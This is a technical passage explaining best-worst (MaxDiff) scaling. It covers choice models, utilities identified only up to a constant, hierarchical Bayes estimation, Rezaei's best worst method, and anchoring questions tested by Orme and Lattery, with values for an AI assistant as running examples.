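An analyst shouldn't mix utilities from different models. With Ana's utilities, the pair model gives honesty a 68% chance of being picked as best, while the logit formula gives it 63%. Fitting the two models to the same answers would therefore produce slightly different utilities.

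*Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (Marley, Flynn and Louviere, 2008) lists the conditions that choices must meet for the pair model to hold. One is that the odds of "honesty best, enjoyment worst" against the reverse do not depend on the other items shown. For Ana these odds are exp(5), or about 148 to 1, in every set that contains both values. The paper also describes a looser model with an extra multiplier for each set, which allows for a person answering more consistently in some sets than in others.

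The pair model also explains why simple counts do so well. To find the probability of all of Ana's answers, we multiply the probabilities of her picks in each set. The top of the resulting fraction is

exp(Σᵢ *u*ᵢ × (times *i* was best − times *i* was worst)),

and the bottom depends only on which sets she saw. Once we know the design, the best-minus-worst counts therefore contain everything that her answers can tell us about her utilities. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* proves a version of this result for options described by several features (2011). The counts still have to go through the model, because the same counts imply different utilities if the competition was different.

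### Why distances come from inconsistent answers

The distances between utilities come from how often a person's answers vary. Take a set with only honesty and safety, for which the logit formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If Ana picks honesty in a share *p* of such comparisons, the formula gives

*u*(honesty) − *u*(safety) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Share of comparisons that honesty wins | Estimated gap in utility |
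|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | no finite value |

A person who always picks honesty over safety shows only that they rank honesty higher, not by how much. Any finite gap between the two scores would leave some chance of picking safety, so a larger gap always fits the answers better. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap therefore grows without limit. The same happens with larger sets if a person never contradicts a fixed ranking. Critics have concluded that best-worst scaling yields only a rank order. Sawtooth Software replies that this would be true of robots, but that people waver between items they value almost equally.

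To demonstrate this, the company simulated 750 respondents whose answers contained a typical amount of error. The true utilities were unevenly spaced. The first four were 5.00, 4.10, 3.90 and 3.00, and their estimates were 5.03, 4.14, 3.91 and 3.03. The simulated errors were exactly the kind the logit model assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

The company's survey about the populations of European countries is a harder test, because real people answered and the true distances are known. France and the United Kingdom have almost the same population (65.2 and 65.1 million), and their average best-worst scores were close, at 18.6 and 17.7. Germany, with 82.3 million, scored 25.4. But Italy, with 59.3 million, scored only 12.0. The score gap between the United Kingdom and Italy was nearly as large as the one between Germany and France, although the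 population gap is about a third as big. Germany has 4.8 times as many people as the Netherlands but scored 9.2 times as high.

These scores are an exponential transformation of the utilities, which exaggerates ratios. But the transformation does not explain Italy's score, since taking logarithms makes the gap between Italy and the United Kingdom larger than the gap between Germany and France. More likely, the scores measure how reliably people told the countries apart, which did not increase evenly with population. Scores for values have the same weakness, as Whitfill and Slocum's objection to the Bradley-Terry model implies.

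### Estimating each person's utilities

A typical respondent sees each value only a few times, so many people will never contradict themselves about a particular pair. Hierarchical Bayes keeps their estimates finite by assuming that they resemble the rest of the sample to some extent. It has two levels:

picks of person *n* follow the choice model with utilities **u**ₙ

**u**ₙ ~ Normal(**μ**, **Σ**)

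In the second line, people's utilities follow a bell-shaped distribution around the population averages **μ**. The matrix **Σ** describes how much people differ on each value and which values they tend to prize together. If people who prize honesty usually prize fairness too, Ana's frequent picks of honesty will also raise her estimated utility for fairness.

The computer starts with rough utilities for everyone. It draws plausible values of **μ** and **Σ** given those utilities, then draws new utilities for each person, favouring values that fit both the person's picks and the population. It repeats these steps thousands of times, discards the early rounds and averages the rest. Orme discarded 10,000 rounds and kept another 10,000. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, discarded 80,000 rounds and kept 40,000 in a survey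 of 448 people about video games. Their software recorded best and worst picks as separate choices and reversed the signs for the worst picks, as in the two logit formulas.

The effect on a perfectly consistent person is easy to calculate for a single pair. Suppose that Ana picks honesty over safety in all four of their comparisons, and that the average gap in the population is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a gap *g* is then proportional to

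[1 / (1 + exp(-*g*))]⁴ × exp(-(*g* − 1)² / 2).

The first part rises with *g* because a larger gap makes her answers more probable. The second part, called the prior, falls as *g* moves away from the population average. Their product peaks at a gap of 1.65. If people differ more, with a standard deviation of 2, the same four answers give an estimate of 2.37. With the original standard deviation, forty consistent answers instead of four would raise the estimate from 1.65 to 2.96. So when a person always answers consistently, the answers determine the direction of the gap, but its estimated size depends heavily on how much other people vary and how many questions the person answered.

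Borrowing from the sample helps most when people have much in common. In the population survey, 72% of respondents had the countries in the right order when Sawtooth Software analysed each person alone, and 80% did with borrowing. The company concedes that borrowing is probably "cheating" here, because everyone was trying to remember the same facts. Values have no such common answer, and pulling an unusual person's scores towards the average may remove a real difference. The pull weakens as people answer more questions. In Orme's data, with each item shown about four times, it was modest. A logit model fitted to each person separately predicted 63.3% of the held-out picks, 0.9 percentage points less than hierarchical Bayes.

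A single bell-shaped distribution also fits some populations poorly. If half the sample puts autonomy first and the other half puts it last, the average falls in the middle and describes neither group. Latent class analysis, which Sawtooth Software also offers, can identify groups with different priorities and estimate utilities for each. A designer who suspects such a split can run both methods and check whether the weights change.

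### Adding a constant changes nothing

Ana and Ben have the same choice probabilities under all of these models, because the constant *c* that separates their utilities cancels out of the formulas for both the best and the worst pick. In the pair model it cancels even earlier, when the utilities are subtracted, since (*u*ᵢ + *c*) − (*u*ⱼ + *c*) = *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ. Asking for worst picks as well as best ones therefore adds information about the gaps between values but not about their overall level.

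To get a unique answer, the analyst has to choose the constant, for instance by setting the utility of enjoyment to zero, which makes Ana's scores 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Hierarchical Bayes doesn't solve this problem, because although a prior could favour one level, that level would come from the analyst's assumptions and not from Ana. Her answer to an anchoring question provides the missing level.

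A poor design can leave more than one constant undetermined. If honesty appears only with safety, and autonomy only with enjoyment, we can shift the scores of either pair up or down without affecting the other pair, so we can't tell from the answers whether safety matters more than autonomy. Software for designing questionnaires therefore checks that every item is linked to every other, directly or through a chain of shared sets.

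The unknown constant remains even when reports of best-worst surveys describe the results as a ratio scale, which can suggest otherwise. Marley and colleagues show that *b*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) is a ratio scale in the standard pair model, but multiplying every *b* by the same number is the same as adding a constant to every *u*. Ana's *b* values are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, and Ben's are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.05. Dividing each person's values by their total gives 0.631, 0.232, 0.085 and 0.052 for both people.

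Those four numbers are each value's chance of being picked as best from this set. A designer could easily mistake them for weights because they are positive and add up to one. Honesty is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as safety, but that doesn't mean it matters 2.7 times as much. A zero would mean that a person never picks the value as best, but the value could still matter to them.

### Rezaei's best worst method

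*Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method* (Rezaei, 2015) introduced a different technique with almost the same name, the best worst method. It helps people weigh criteria in a decision, such as the price and safety of a car. The person chooses a best and a worst criterion only once, from the full list, and then judges numerically how much more important one criterion is than another.

The procedure has five steps, which Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Method*, sets out in a review of the method's first decade:

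1. List the criteria.
2. Choose the most important criterion (the best) and the least important (the worst).
3. Compare the best criterion with each of the others on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).
4. Compare each of the others with the worst criterion on the same scale.
5. Find the weights that fit these judgements most closely.

With *n* criteria, this takes 2*n* − 3 comparisons. A best-worst pick from *n* items also settles 2*n* − 3 pairs, but here the person has to supply a separate number for each comparison.

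Suppose Ana considers only honesty, safety and enjoyment. She judges honesty to be 2 times as important as safety and 8 times as important as enjoyment, and safety to be 4 times as important as enjoyment. Her answers are consistent because 2 × 4 = 8. The weights are therefore in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1, and we divide each number by their sum, 13, so that the weights add up to one. Honesty gets 8/13 (0.615), safety 4/13 (0.308) and enjoyment 1/13 (0.077).

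Now suppose she says that safety is 7 times as important as enjoyment and leaves her other answers alone. Since 2 × 7 is 14 and not 8, no weights can satisfy all three judgements. The method then chooses the weights *w* that make the largest error as small as possible:

minimise ξ, where |*w*_best / *w*ⱼ − *a*_best,ⱼ| ≤ ξ and |*w*ⱼ / *w*_worst − *a*ⱼ,worst| ≤ ξ for every criterion *j*.

Here *a* stands for the person's stated ratios, and the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. In Ana's case the smallest possible ξ is 0.64. The fitted ratios are 1.36, 8.64 and 6.36 instead of the stated 2, 8 and 7, and the weights are 0.54 for honesty, 0.40 for safety and 0.06 for enjoyment. With more criteria, several sets of weights may fit equally well. A linear version, which minimises errors such as |*w*_best − *a*_best,ⱼ *w*ⱼ|, usually gives a single answer, and Rezaei thinks it is probably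 the most widely used.

The consistency ratio compares the error with the largest one possible. Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2020), in *Consistency issues in the best worst method*, give an equation for the maximum, in which *a* is the stated ratio of the best criterion to the worst:

ξ² − (1 + 2*a*)ξ + (*a*² − *a*) = 0.

For *a* = 8, the smaller solution is 4.47, so Ana's consistency ratio is 0.64 / 4.47 = 0.14. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less consistency, and zero means that the judgements agree perfectly. Liang and colleagues observe that people had used the ratio without any threshold for deciding when it was too high, and they calculated a table of thresholds. They also propose a simpler ratio that needs no optimisation. It is the largest value, over all criteria, of

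|*a*_best,ⱼ × *a*ⱼ,worst − *a*_best,worst| / (*a*²_best,worst − *a*_best,worst).

Ana's is |2 × 7 − 8| / (64 − 8) = 0.11. A survey can show her this figure immediately and mark her judgements about safety as the ones that conflict.

Best-worst scaling estimates the distances between items from inconsistencies in people's choices, so a perfectly consistent person reveals only an order. In Rezaei's method people state the distances themselves, so inconsistency is simply error. His method suits interviews with a few experts, who can produce complete weights from a handful of answers, but it requires people to know what "8 times as important" means. Rezaei acknowledges that people interpret the scale's verbal labels differently, and that capping the scale at 9 compresses very strong judgements. He argues that people underrate criteria when comparing them with the best one and overrate them when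 comparing them with the worst, and that the two errors tend to cancel. He cites several experiments in support, but he invented the method, so he is not a neutral reviewer.

Taken at face value, the stated ratios give each person's weights a true zero, which best-worst utilities lack. The weights still don't show how much the values matter to someone overall, because dividing by the total removes that information. Suppose we could measure strength of concern directly, and Ana scored 80 for honesty, 40 for safety and 10 for enjoyment, while Ben scored 8, 4 and 1. Both would state the ratios 2, 8 and 4 and get the weights 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The weights also depend on the length of the list. If Ana added privacy and considered it as important as safety, her weight for honesty would fall from 8/13 to 8/17, even though she cared about honesty as much as before.

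## Adding a question that fixes the zero point

Best-worst choices determine a person's utilities only up to a constant. To find the constant, a survey has to compare the values with something besides one another. In an anchoring question, respondents indicate which values pass a threshold, such as "important to me". The analyst then treats the threshold as an extra item with a utility of zero, so values that pass should get positive scores and values that fail should get negative ones. Respondents can answer the anchoring question after every choice set (indirect anchoring) or once at the end, for the whole list (direct anchoring).

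### Asking after every choice set

Louviere proposed the indirect method, which market researchers also call dual response. It has three steps:

1. The respondent sees a choice set, such as honesty, safety, autonomy and enjoyment, and picks the best and the worst.
2. While the same values are still on the screen, the survey asks whether all, some or none of them pass the threshold.
3. The respondent does the same for every other set.

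Orme introduces the second question with "Considering just these four features…" and offers three answers: all four are important, none of these four are important, or some are important and some are not. The word "none" helps because a hurried reader could take "all four are not important" to mean that only some are important.

Ana, whose four values all matter to her, should answer "all", and Ben should answer "none". Either answer shows where all four values stand relative to the threshold. "Some" is less informative because it implies only that the best value passes and the worst one fails, which leaves the middle two undecided.

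### Coding the three answers

A choice model is fitted only to choices, so the analyst must convert each answer to the added question into choices that involve the threshold. Lattery (2010) writes out this coding row by row in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*. In an ordinary best-worst analysis, one of the items is the reference and has a utility of zero. Here the threshold is the reference instead, and every item gets its own utility, so a study of 12 items is analysed as if it had 13, with the threshold as the extra item.

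The coding uses two artificial tasks. In the first, the respondent supposedly picks the highest of five alternatives, the four values and the threshold:

| Alternative | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software calculates an alternative's utility by multiplying each number in its row by the utility of the value heading that column, then adding the results. The threshold's row contains only zeros, so its utility is zero for everyone. The study's other values have columns of zeros in this task.

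In the second task, the respondent supposedly picks the lowest of the same five alternatives. The signs are reversed, as they are for ordinary worst picks:

| Alternative | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the respondent picked honesty as best and enjoyment as worst. The three answers then enter the data as follows.

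| Answer | What the analyst does with the two picks | What the analyst adds |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Keeps them as choices among the four values | A "lowest" task that the threshold wins |
| None pass | Keeps them as choices among the four values | A "highest" task that the threshold wins |
| Some pass | Replaces them with a "highest" task that honesty wins and a "lowest" task that enjoyment wins | Nothing |

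If the threshold is the lowest of the five, all four values are above it, and if it is the highest, all four are below it. If the answer is "some", honesty is above the threshold and enjoyment is below it.

The logit formula gives the probability of each coded task. Since exp(0) = 1, the threshold contributes a 1 to each sum:

P(all pass) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(-*u*ⱼ))

P(none pass) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ))

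| Coded task | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is lowest ("all") | 0.463 | 0.025 |
| Threshold is highest ("none") | 0.030 | 0.510 |
| Honesty is highest ("some") | 0.612 | 0.309 |
| Enjoyment is lowest ("some") | 0.281 | 0.510 |

Without the threshold, Ana's and Ben's utilities gave the same probabilities. With it, an answer of "all" is 18 times as probable with Ana's utilities as with Ben's, and "none" is 17 times as probable with Ben's as with Ana's. Adding a constant to all of a person's utilities therefore changes how well those utilities fit the answers.

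These coded tasks are not a full probability model of the three answers. For Ana, the probabilities of "all" and "none" leave 0.507 for "some", but the coding gives "some" 0.521. That is the chance that the threshold is not the highest alternative (0.970) multiplied by the chance that it is not the lowest (0.537). The three probabilities then add up to 1.014, because treating the two tasks as independent allows the threshold to be both the highest and the lowest alternative.

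The excess is small, but it is a reason not to report that Ana would say "all" 46% of the time. That figure also depends on the coding. Orme's own calculations used four separate comparisons, one between each value and the threshold, instead of the single added task. With Ana's utilities, this coding lowers the chance that all four values are chosen over the threshold from 0.463 to 0.382. Orme also tried the more compact single task and found that it gave essentially identical scores.

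*Anchored MaxDiff*, a manual page for the survey analysis program Q, describes another approach. Q turns each set into a partial ranking that includes the threshold, which it calls "Zero". Only the order of the numbers in the ranking matters.

| Answer | Honesty (best) | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment (worst) | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Some pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
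| None pass | -1 | -2 | -2 | -3 | 0 |

When two alternatives have the same number, the program treats the set as providing no evidence about their order. Safety, autonomy and the threshold all have a 0 in the middle row for this reason. A single ranking avoids the impossible combination in the two-task coding because it can't place the threshold both first and last.

### The early coding that ignored "some"

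The first version of this coding, which Sawtooth Software suggested and Orme published in 2009, added a task for "all" and for "none" but did nothing when a respondent answered "some". A "some" answer leaves the middle values undecided, but it does show that the best value passes and the worst one fails. The coding discarded that information, and the remaining answers biased people's scores.

The table shows why. It gives the probabilities of the coded answers when the computer adds a constant to all four of Ana's utilities.

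| Constant added | "All" | "Some" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

A respondent may answer "all" after some sets and "some" after others. If the data contain only the "all" answers, a larger constant always fits them better, so the estimates rise until every value has a positive score. Coding the "some" answers as well prevents this, because a large constant makes them very improbable. If a respondent mixes "none" with "some", leaving out the "some" answers pulls all the scores below zero.

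Lattery examined answers from 163 people, who each completed 15 sets of four items from a list of 20. His threshold was "Very Important". About 72% of the anchoring answers were "some", and the early coding discarded them. The estimates did not converge, even when he changed the number of iterations and the prior.

The early coding also got the signs of the scores wrong for most people. Only 50 of the 163 respondents (31%) had a pattern of signs that agreed with their answers. The 77 people who mixed "all" and "some" answers all received positive scores for all 20 items, although their answers imply that at least one item failed the threshold. The 17 people who mixed "none" and "some" all received only negative scores. Another 28 people answered "some" every time and so contributed no anchoring data, but 12 of them still received scores that were all positive or all negative, probably because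 their estimates drew on the rest of the sample.

Paul Johnson, of the research firm Western Wats, suggested correcting the coding by inserting the threshold into both the best and worst tasks whenever a respondent answers "some". Orme added this to his paper in 2010. With the corrected coding, Lattery's estimates stabilized and their signs agreed with the answers for 162 of the 163 people; the other person had given contradictory answers. This check uses the same answers that went into the model, so it shows that the coding preserves what people reported, but it can't show whether they judged the threshold well.

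An analyst who looked only at rankings would have missed the error, because the order of each person's scores was almost the same under every coding. The average correlation with the unanchored results was 0.988. To catch this kind of mistake, we can count the people who answered "some" at least once but whose scores are all on one side of zero.

### How a value can stay unanchored

Even with the correct coding, it can remain unclear whether a value is above or below the threshold. This happens when a person never picks the value as best or worst and answers "some" after every set that contains it.

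For example, suppose a respondent to the balanced design for seven values consistently ranks them in the order honesty, safety, autonomy, fairness, privacy, kindness, enjoyment, and that only the first three pass the threshold.

| Set | Values shown, from most to least important | Best | Worst | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty, autonomy, fairness, enjoyment | Honesty | Enjoyment | Some |
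| 2 | Safety, fairness, privacy, enjoyment | Safety | Enjoyment | Some |
| 3 | Autonomy, fairness, privacy, kindness | Autonomy | Kindness | Some |
| 4 | Honesty, privacy, kindness, enjoyment | Honesty | Enjoyment | Some |
| 5 | Honesty, safety, fairness, kindness | Honesty | Kindness | Some |
| 6 | Honesty, safety, autonomy, privacy | Honesty | Privacy | Some |
| 7 | Safety, autonomy, kindness, enjoyment | Safety | Enjoyment | Some |

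The respondent picks honesty, safety and autonomy as best at least once each, so they must pass the threshold. The respondent picks privacy, kindness and enjoyment as worst at least once each, so they must fail it. Fairness appears four times but is never best or worst. If fairness also passed the threshold, the respondent would give the same seven answers.

The software will still give fairness a positive or negative score. The sign depends on how far fairness lies from the other values and, with hierarchical Bayes, on where other people place it. A designer who plans to drop every value below zero should check which signs come from a person's own answers and which come from the model.

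How often people answer "some" depends on the size of the sets and on the share of values that pass. If each value passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for a set of *k* values

P(some) = 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When half the values pass, four of them all pass with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and all fail with the same probability, which leaves 0.875 for "some". Lattery calculates these shares for sets of four and five, including the following:

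| Share of values that pass | "Some" expected with four values | "Some" expected with five values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 70% | 75.2% | 83.0% |
| 80% | 58.9% | 67.2% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 41.0% |

The shares are the same when 30%, 20% or 10% of the values pass. Short lists can produce a higher share of mixed sets than the formula predicts, as in the example, where all seven sets got "some".

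An answer of "all" or "none" places all four values in a set above or below the zero point, while "some" places only the best and the worst. A set of four therefore places 2.25 values on average when half of the list is above the zero point, and 3.3 when 90% of it is. Lattery recommends four items per set for indirect anchoring, five at most, and the direct method for larger sets. Sawtooth Software's *Anchored MaxDiff*, a page in the manual for its survey software, advises at most four, and the software displays a warning for larger sets. With two items per set, every answer places both, because one is the best and the other the worst, but the questionnaire then needs many more sets.

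### Asking once about the whole list

In direct anchoring, the respondent first completes all the choice sets, then sees the full list and ticks every value that passes the threshold. Each value gets its own answer, so every value is anchored unless the respondent skips it.

Lattery codes the answers as at most two extra tasks per person. Suppose the respondent from the last example ticks honesty, safety, autonomy and fairness, but not privacy, kindness or enjoyment. The first task contains the threshold and the ticked values, with signs reversed, and the second contains the threshold and the unticked values. The threshold is coded as the chosen option in both tasks.

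| Task | Alternative | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Fairness | Privacy | Kindness | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Safety | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Autonomy | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Threshold (wins) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
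| 2 | Kindness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Threshold (wins) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first task places the threshold below every ticked value, and the second places it above every unticked value. If someone ticks all the values or none of them, the analyst adds only one task. For Ana and Ben, with their four values, these tasks would be the same as the "all" task and the "none" task, with the same probabilities of 0.463 and 0.510.

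The alternative is to add one yes-or-no comparison with the threshold for each value:

P(*i* passes) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*u*ᵢ))

This gives Ana probabilities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62 for her four values, and Ben 0.38, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.05. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each value add up to one, so this coding is a valid probability model of the ticks, as long as a person judges each value separately.

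Lattery tried both codings and found that the utilities differed slightly, mainly in being more spread out under separate comparisons. The formulas suggest this is because separate comparisons make the answers push utilities away from the threshold more strongly. If ten ticked values all start with a utility of zero, raising one of them slightly improves the fit 5.5 times as much under separate comparisons as in a single task with all ten. The choice of coding hardly affects the order of the values, but it does affect the size of the scores, so an analyst who wants to use the scores as weights should report the coding.

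With a long list, the survey can ask about only some of the values. Sawtooth Software's manual suggests using the person's own best-worst answers to choose values ranging from favourites to least favourites. With 30 items, these could be the ones ranked 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th, 20th, 25th and 30th. If the first three pass and the others fail, the threshold lies between the 10th and 15th items. The best-worst utilities then show which side of the threshold each remaining item falls on, except for the four between those two. Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff anchoring*, a help page for a more automated version, gives a default of seven items and a minimum of five, and recommends more for longer lists. If a person gives no answer about an item, the software adds no threshold information for it.

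Instead of ticking boxes, people can sort the values into two groups or rate them on a five-point scale, where the top one or two points count as above the threshold. The direct question usually puts fewer values above the threshold than the other method does.

### Fitting the model

Once the answers are in this form, estimation works as it does for ordinary best-worst data. The software fits each person's original picks and the coded tasks together, with the threshold fixed at zero. Sawtooth Software offers anchored versions of the pooled logit model, latent class analysis and hierarchical Bayes. Centring each person's utilities afterwards would remove the level that the anchoring question measured.

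When some of a person's values pass and others fail, the threshold must lie between them. When all of them pass, we learn only that the threshold is below them all. Raising that person's scores relative to the threshold then always improves the fit, and the scores stay finite only because hierarchical Bayes borrows information from other respondents.

Suppose we know the gaps between Ana's utilities, and that people's average utilities for the four values follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2. If Ana answers "all" four times about these values, the most probable estimate of her average is 3.2. If she answers "all" ten times, the estimate rises to 4.0, although her true average is 1.6. Her answers to the anchoring question correctly indicate that all four values matter to her, but they don't measure how far above the threshold the values are. The same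 problem arises when a person ticks the entire list in the direct method.

### Choosing the threshold

The wording of the threshold defines what zero means. Lattery used "Very Important", and Sawtooth Software's example is "important to me". QuestionPro, another survey company, asks people to separate "must-haves" from "nice to have" items. If "very important" is 1.5 points above "important" for Ana, changing the threshold from "important" to "very important" would change her scores from 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 to 1.5, 0.5, -0.5 and -1. Autonomy and enjoyment would then have negative scores even though both are important to her.

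The threshold question also has to concern the same subject as the best-worst question. If people choose which values matter most in a medical assistant, a follow-up about what is "important to me" may lead them to think about their own lives. It would be clearer to ask whether each value is "important in how this assistant answers patients". Both questions should also be about the same quality. "Important" matches "most important", but "acceptable" might put the values in a different order, and the model can't handle a threshold on a different scale from the items.

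A designer who plans to ignore every value below zero needs a threshold that matches this decision, such as "should make a difference to how the assistant responds". But most people will probably say that every widely shared value meets such a low threshold, and their answers will then give little information about how far above zero the values are. A threshold of "very important" or "must-have" would divide a list of widely shared values more evenly, but a value could fall below it and still deserve some weight.

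Questions about importance can't separate values that people don't care about from values they oppose. Somebody may consider tradition irrelevant and power objectionable, and would answer that neither is important. Sawtooth Software's manual mentions a boundary between positive and negative impact as another option. A survey about an AI system could ask whether people want it to promote each value, which would put zero between wanted and unwanted. This wording suits a list that includes contested values, although a value that people only mildly want would also score above zero.

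Market researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a decision as the threshold. Liu, Büschken and colleagues (2025) combine best-worst answers with choices between whole products in *Integrating Conjoint and Maximum Difference Scaling Data*. They measure every feature of a large-screen television against a common reference level, the "outside good", which in such studies usually means buying none of the products on offer. Values have no obvious equivalent to buying nothing, so a survey about them has to describe the threshold in words.

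Any of these words can bring back yea-saying. Sawtooth Software warns that if an analysis groups people by their anchored scores, the groups may differ mainly in how readily people agree. It recommends forming the groups from unanchored scores and then using the anchored scores to describe them.

### Anchoring with ratings

Before Louviere's question became widely known, researchers tried to set the zero point by combining best-worst choices with ratings. *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff* (Orme, 2009) tested this approach on 30 political issues shortly before the 2008 US presidential election. Orme surveyed only people who leaned Democratic, to keep opinions similar. A first group of 150 people answered best-worst questions about all 30 issues. He then showed new groups either the 15 most popular or the 15 least popular issues, and tested whether an anchor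 could put the two halves back together on one scale.

In two of the new groups, each person rated five issues on a scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Orme placed the threshold between the third and fourth points, because this divided the ratings roughly in half, and coded each rated issue as winning or losing against it. The recombined scores explained 70% of the variation in the original ones. He estimated that no method could explain more than about 96%, because the samples differed.

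The ratings fell short because people adjusted them to the list they saw. People who saw only unpopular issues gave their favourite an average rating of 3.99, and people who saw only popular ones gave theirs 3.98. From these averages alone, one would conclude that the lists were equally good.

Orme improved the result by asking people to name the two best and two worst things that leaders could concentrate on, and to rate these alongside the issues on the list. The share explained rose to 83%, and then to 91% when he dropped the ratings and had people compare their own suggestions directly with issues on the list. Among those who saw the unpopular issues, 70% preferred their own top suggestion to the best issue on the list, compared with 25% of those who saw the popular ones. But 15% of respondents couldn't provide four usable suggestions, and one person's idea of the best possible policy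 may be far more ambitious than another's. The test also measured how well the method recovers group averages, which is easier than finding each person's zero point.

The model can also use the ratings in more detail. *A new model for the fusion of maxdiff scaling and ratings data* (Magidson, Thomas and Vermunt, 2009) presented an early method for merging the two kinds of data. The software Q treats a person's ratings as one more ranking and inserts the anchor as an extra alternative with a fixed rating. If that rating is 7 out of 10, values rated 8 or more rank above the anchor and values rated 6 or less rank below it. The ratings also help determine the order of the values, whereas a pass-or-fail coding uses them only to find the zero point.

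For a survey about values, that extra influence is a drawback as well as a benefit. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) compared rankings and ratings of what people value in their work, and argued that each format has its own features that prevent a perfect match. Merging the two in one model means assuming that they measure the same thing. Where they disagree, habits such as rating everything highly can therefore affect the relative scores, which best-worst questions were meant to protect from such habits.

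## What happened when the two anchoring questions were tested

An anchor is useful only if people apply much the same threshold whatever else is on the list, and if their judgment of which items pass it is related to how they act. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly in market research, with items such as restaurant features and video games. People may not judge honesty or autonomy the way they judge a video game, so the results may not apply to moral values. In the test closest to a survey about values, people said which causes they would give money to.

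### Putting a divided list back together

Orme tested whether indirect anchoring could show which of two separate lists was better, which ordinary best-worst questions can't do. In June 2009 he surveyed frequent users of fast-food drive-throughs about 24 features of the service. A first group of 111 people answered 12 sets of four, and he ranked the features by average score. A week later he showed new respondents either the 12 strongest features or the 12 weakest, in nine sets of four, and asked the indirect question after each set. Nobody in the second round compared features across the two lists, so only the threshold could show which list was better.

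| Answer after a set | People who saw the 12 strongest | People who saw the 12 weakest |
|---|---|---|
| All four are important | 44% | 16% |
| None are important | 3% | 12% |
| Some are important | 53% | 73% |

In the drive-through study, people adjusted their standards to the list far less than in Orme's earlier test with political issues. In the scores from two separate groups of 54 people, all 12 strong features ranked above all 12 weak ones. These scores explained 95% of the variation in the first-round scores (R² = 0.95).

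Those two groups had first named important features in their own words, and the survey kept reminding them of their answers. Two other groups, of 57 and 60 people, skipped this step, and the R-squared was still 0.94. The step took about 28 seconds and hardly improved accuracy, though Orme points out that the answers can reveal important items missing from the list.

Much of the 95% comes from telling the two lists apart. If the original scores were evenly spaced, knowing which half a feature belonged to would explain 75% of the variation. Orme's result is well above that, and above the 91% he reached with earlier methods. But in the groups that skipped the open-ended step, the new scores matched the old ones much less closely for the weak features than for the strong ones, probably because people answered less carefully about features they cared little about. Orme doesn't state whether he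 recalculated these results after correcting his coding of "some" answers.

The added question took about 3 seconds per set. The median time for nine sets was 232 seconds with it and 204 seconds without it. This estimate is rough because different people answered the two versions. The test also concerns group averages, which can be right even when many individual thresholds are wrong.

### Stricter answers on the checklist

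Lattery compared the two anchors within the same 569 respondents, who answered the indirect question after every set and ticked the "very important" items on a list at the end. Another 563 respondents only ticked the list. The two groups' ticks were similar, so answering the indirect questions first made no measurable difference.

His main group of 163 people saw all 20 items, in 15 sets of four. The direct method gave 160 of them scores whose signs matched their answers. The indirect method, with its corrected coding, did so for 162. The three people whose direct scores failed this check had ticked an item as very important but ranked it below one they left unticked. The check is lenient, because a person who ticks only some items needs just one positive and one negative score to pass.

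The checklist took about 19 seconds for all 20 items, spread over two screens. Each indirect question took 4.3 seconds, so fifteen come to about 65 seconds, although Lattery's paper gives a total of 1 minute 21 seconds. On either figure, the indirect method took more than three times as long. People who answered the extra questions were about as satisfied with the survey, giving it an average of 4.00 out of 5, against 4.08 from those who only ticked the list.

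The two methods often disagreed about which items were very important. In about 15% of cases in the main group, a person's indirect answers about an item were contradictory or gave no information. In the remaining cases, the methods agreed 76% of the time. In 20%, the item passed only the indirect threshold, and in 4% it passed only the direct one. An item exactly at the direct threshold had an indirect score of about 1.3. Subtracting 1.3 from Ana's scores would put autonomy (1) and enjoyment (0.5) below zero, even though her opinions had not changed.

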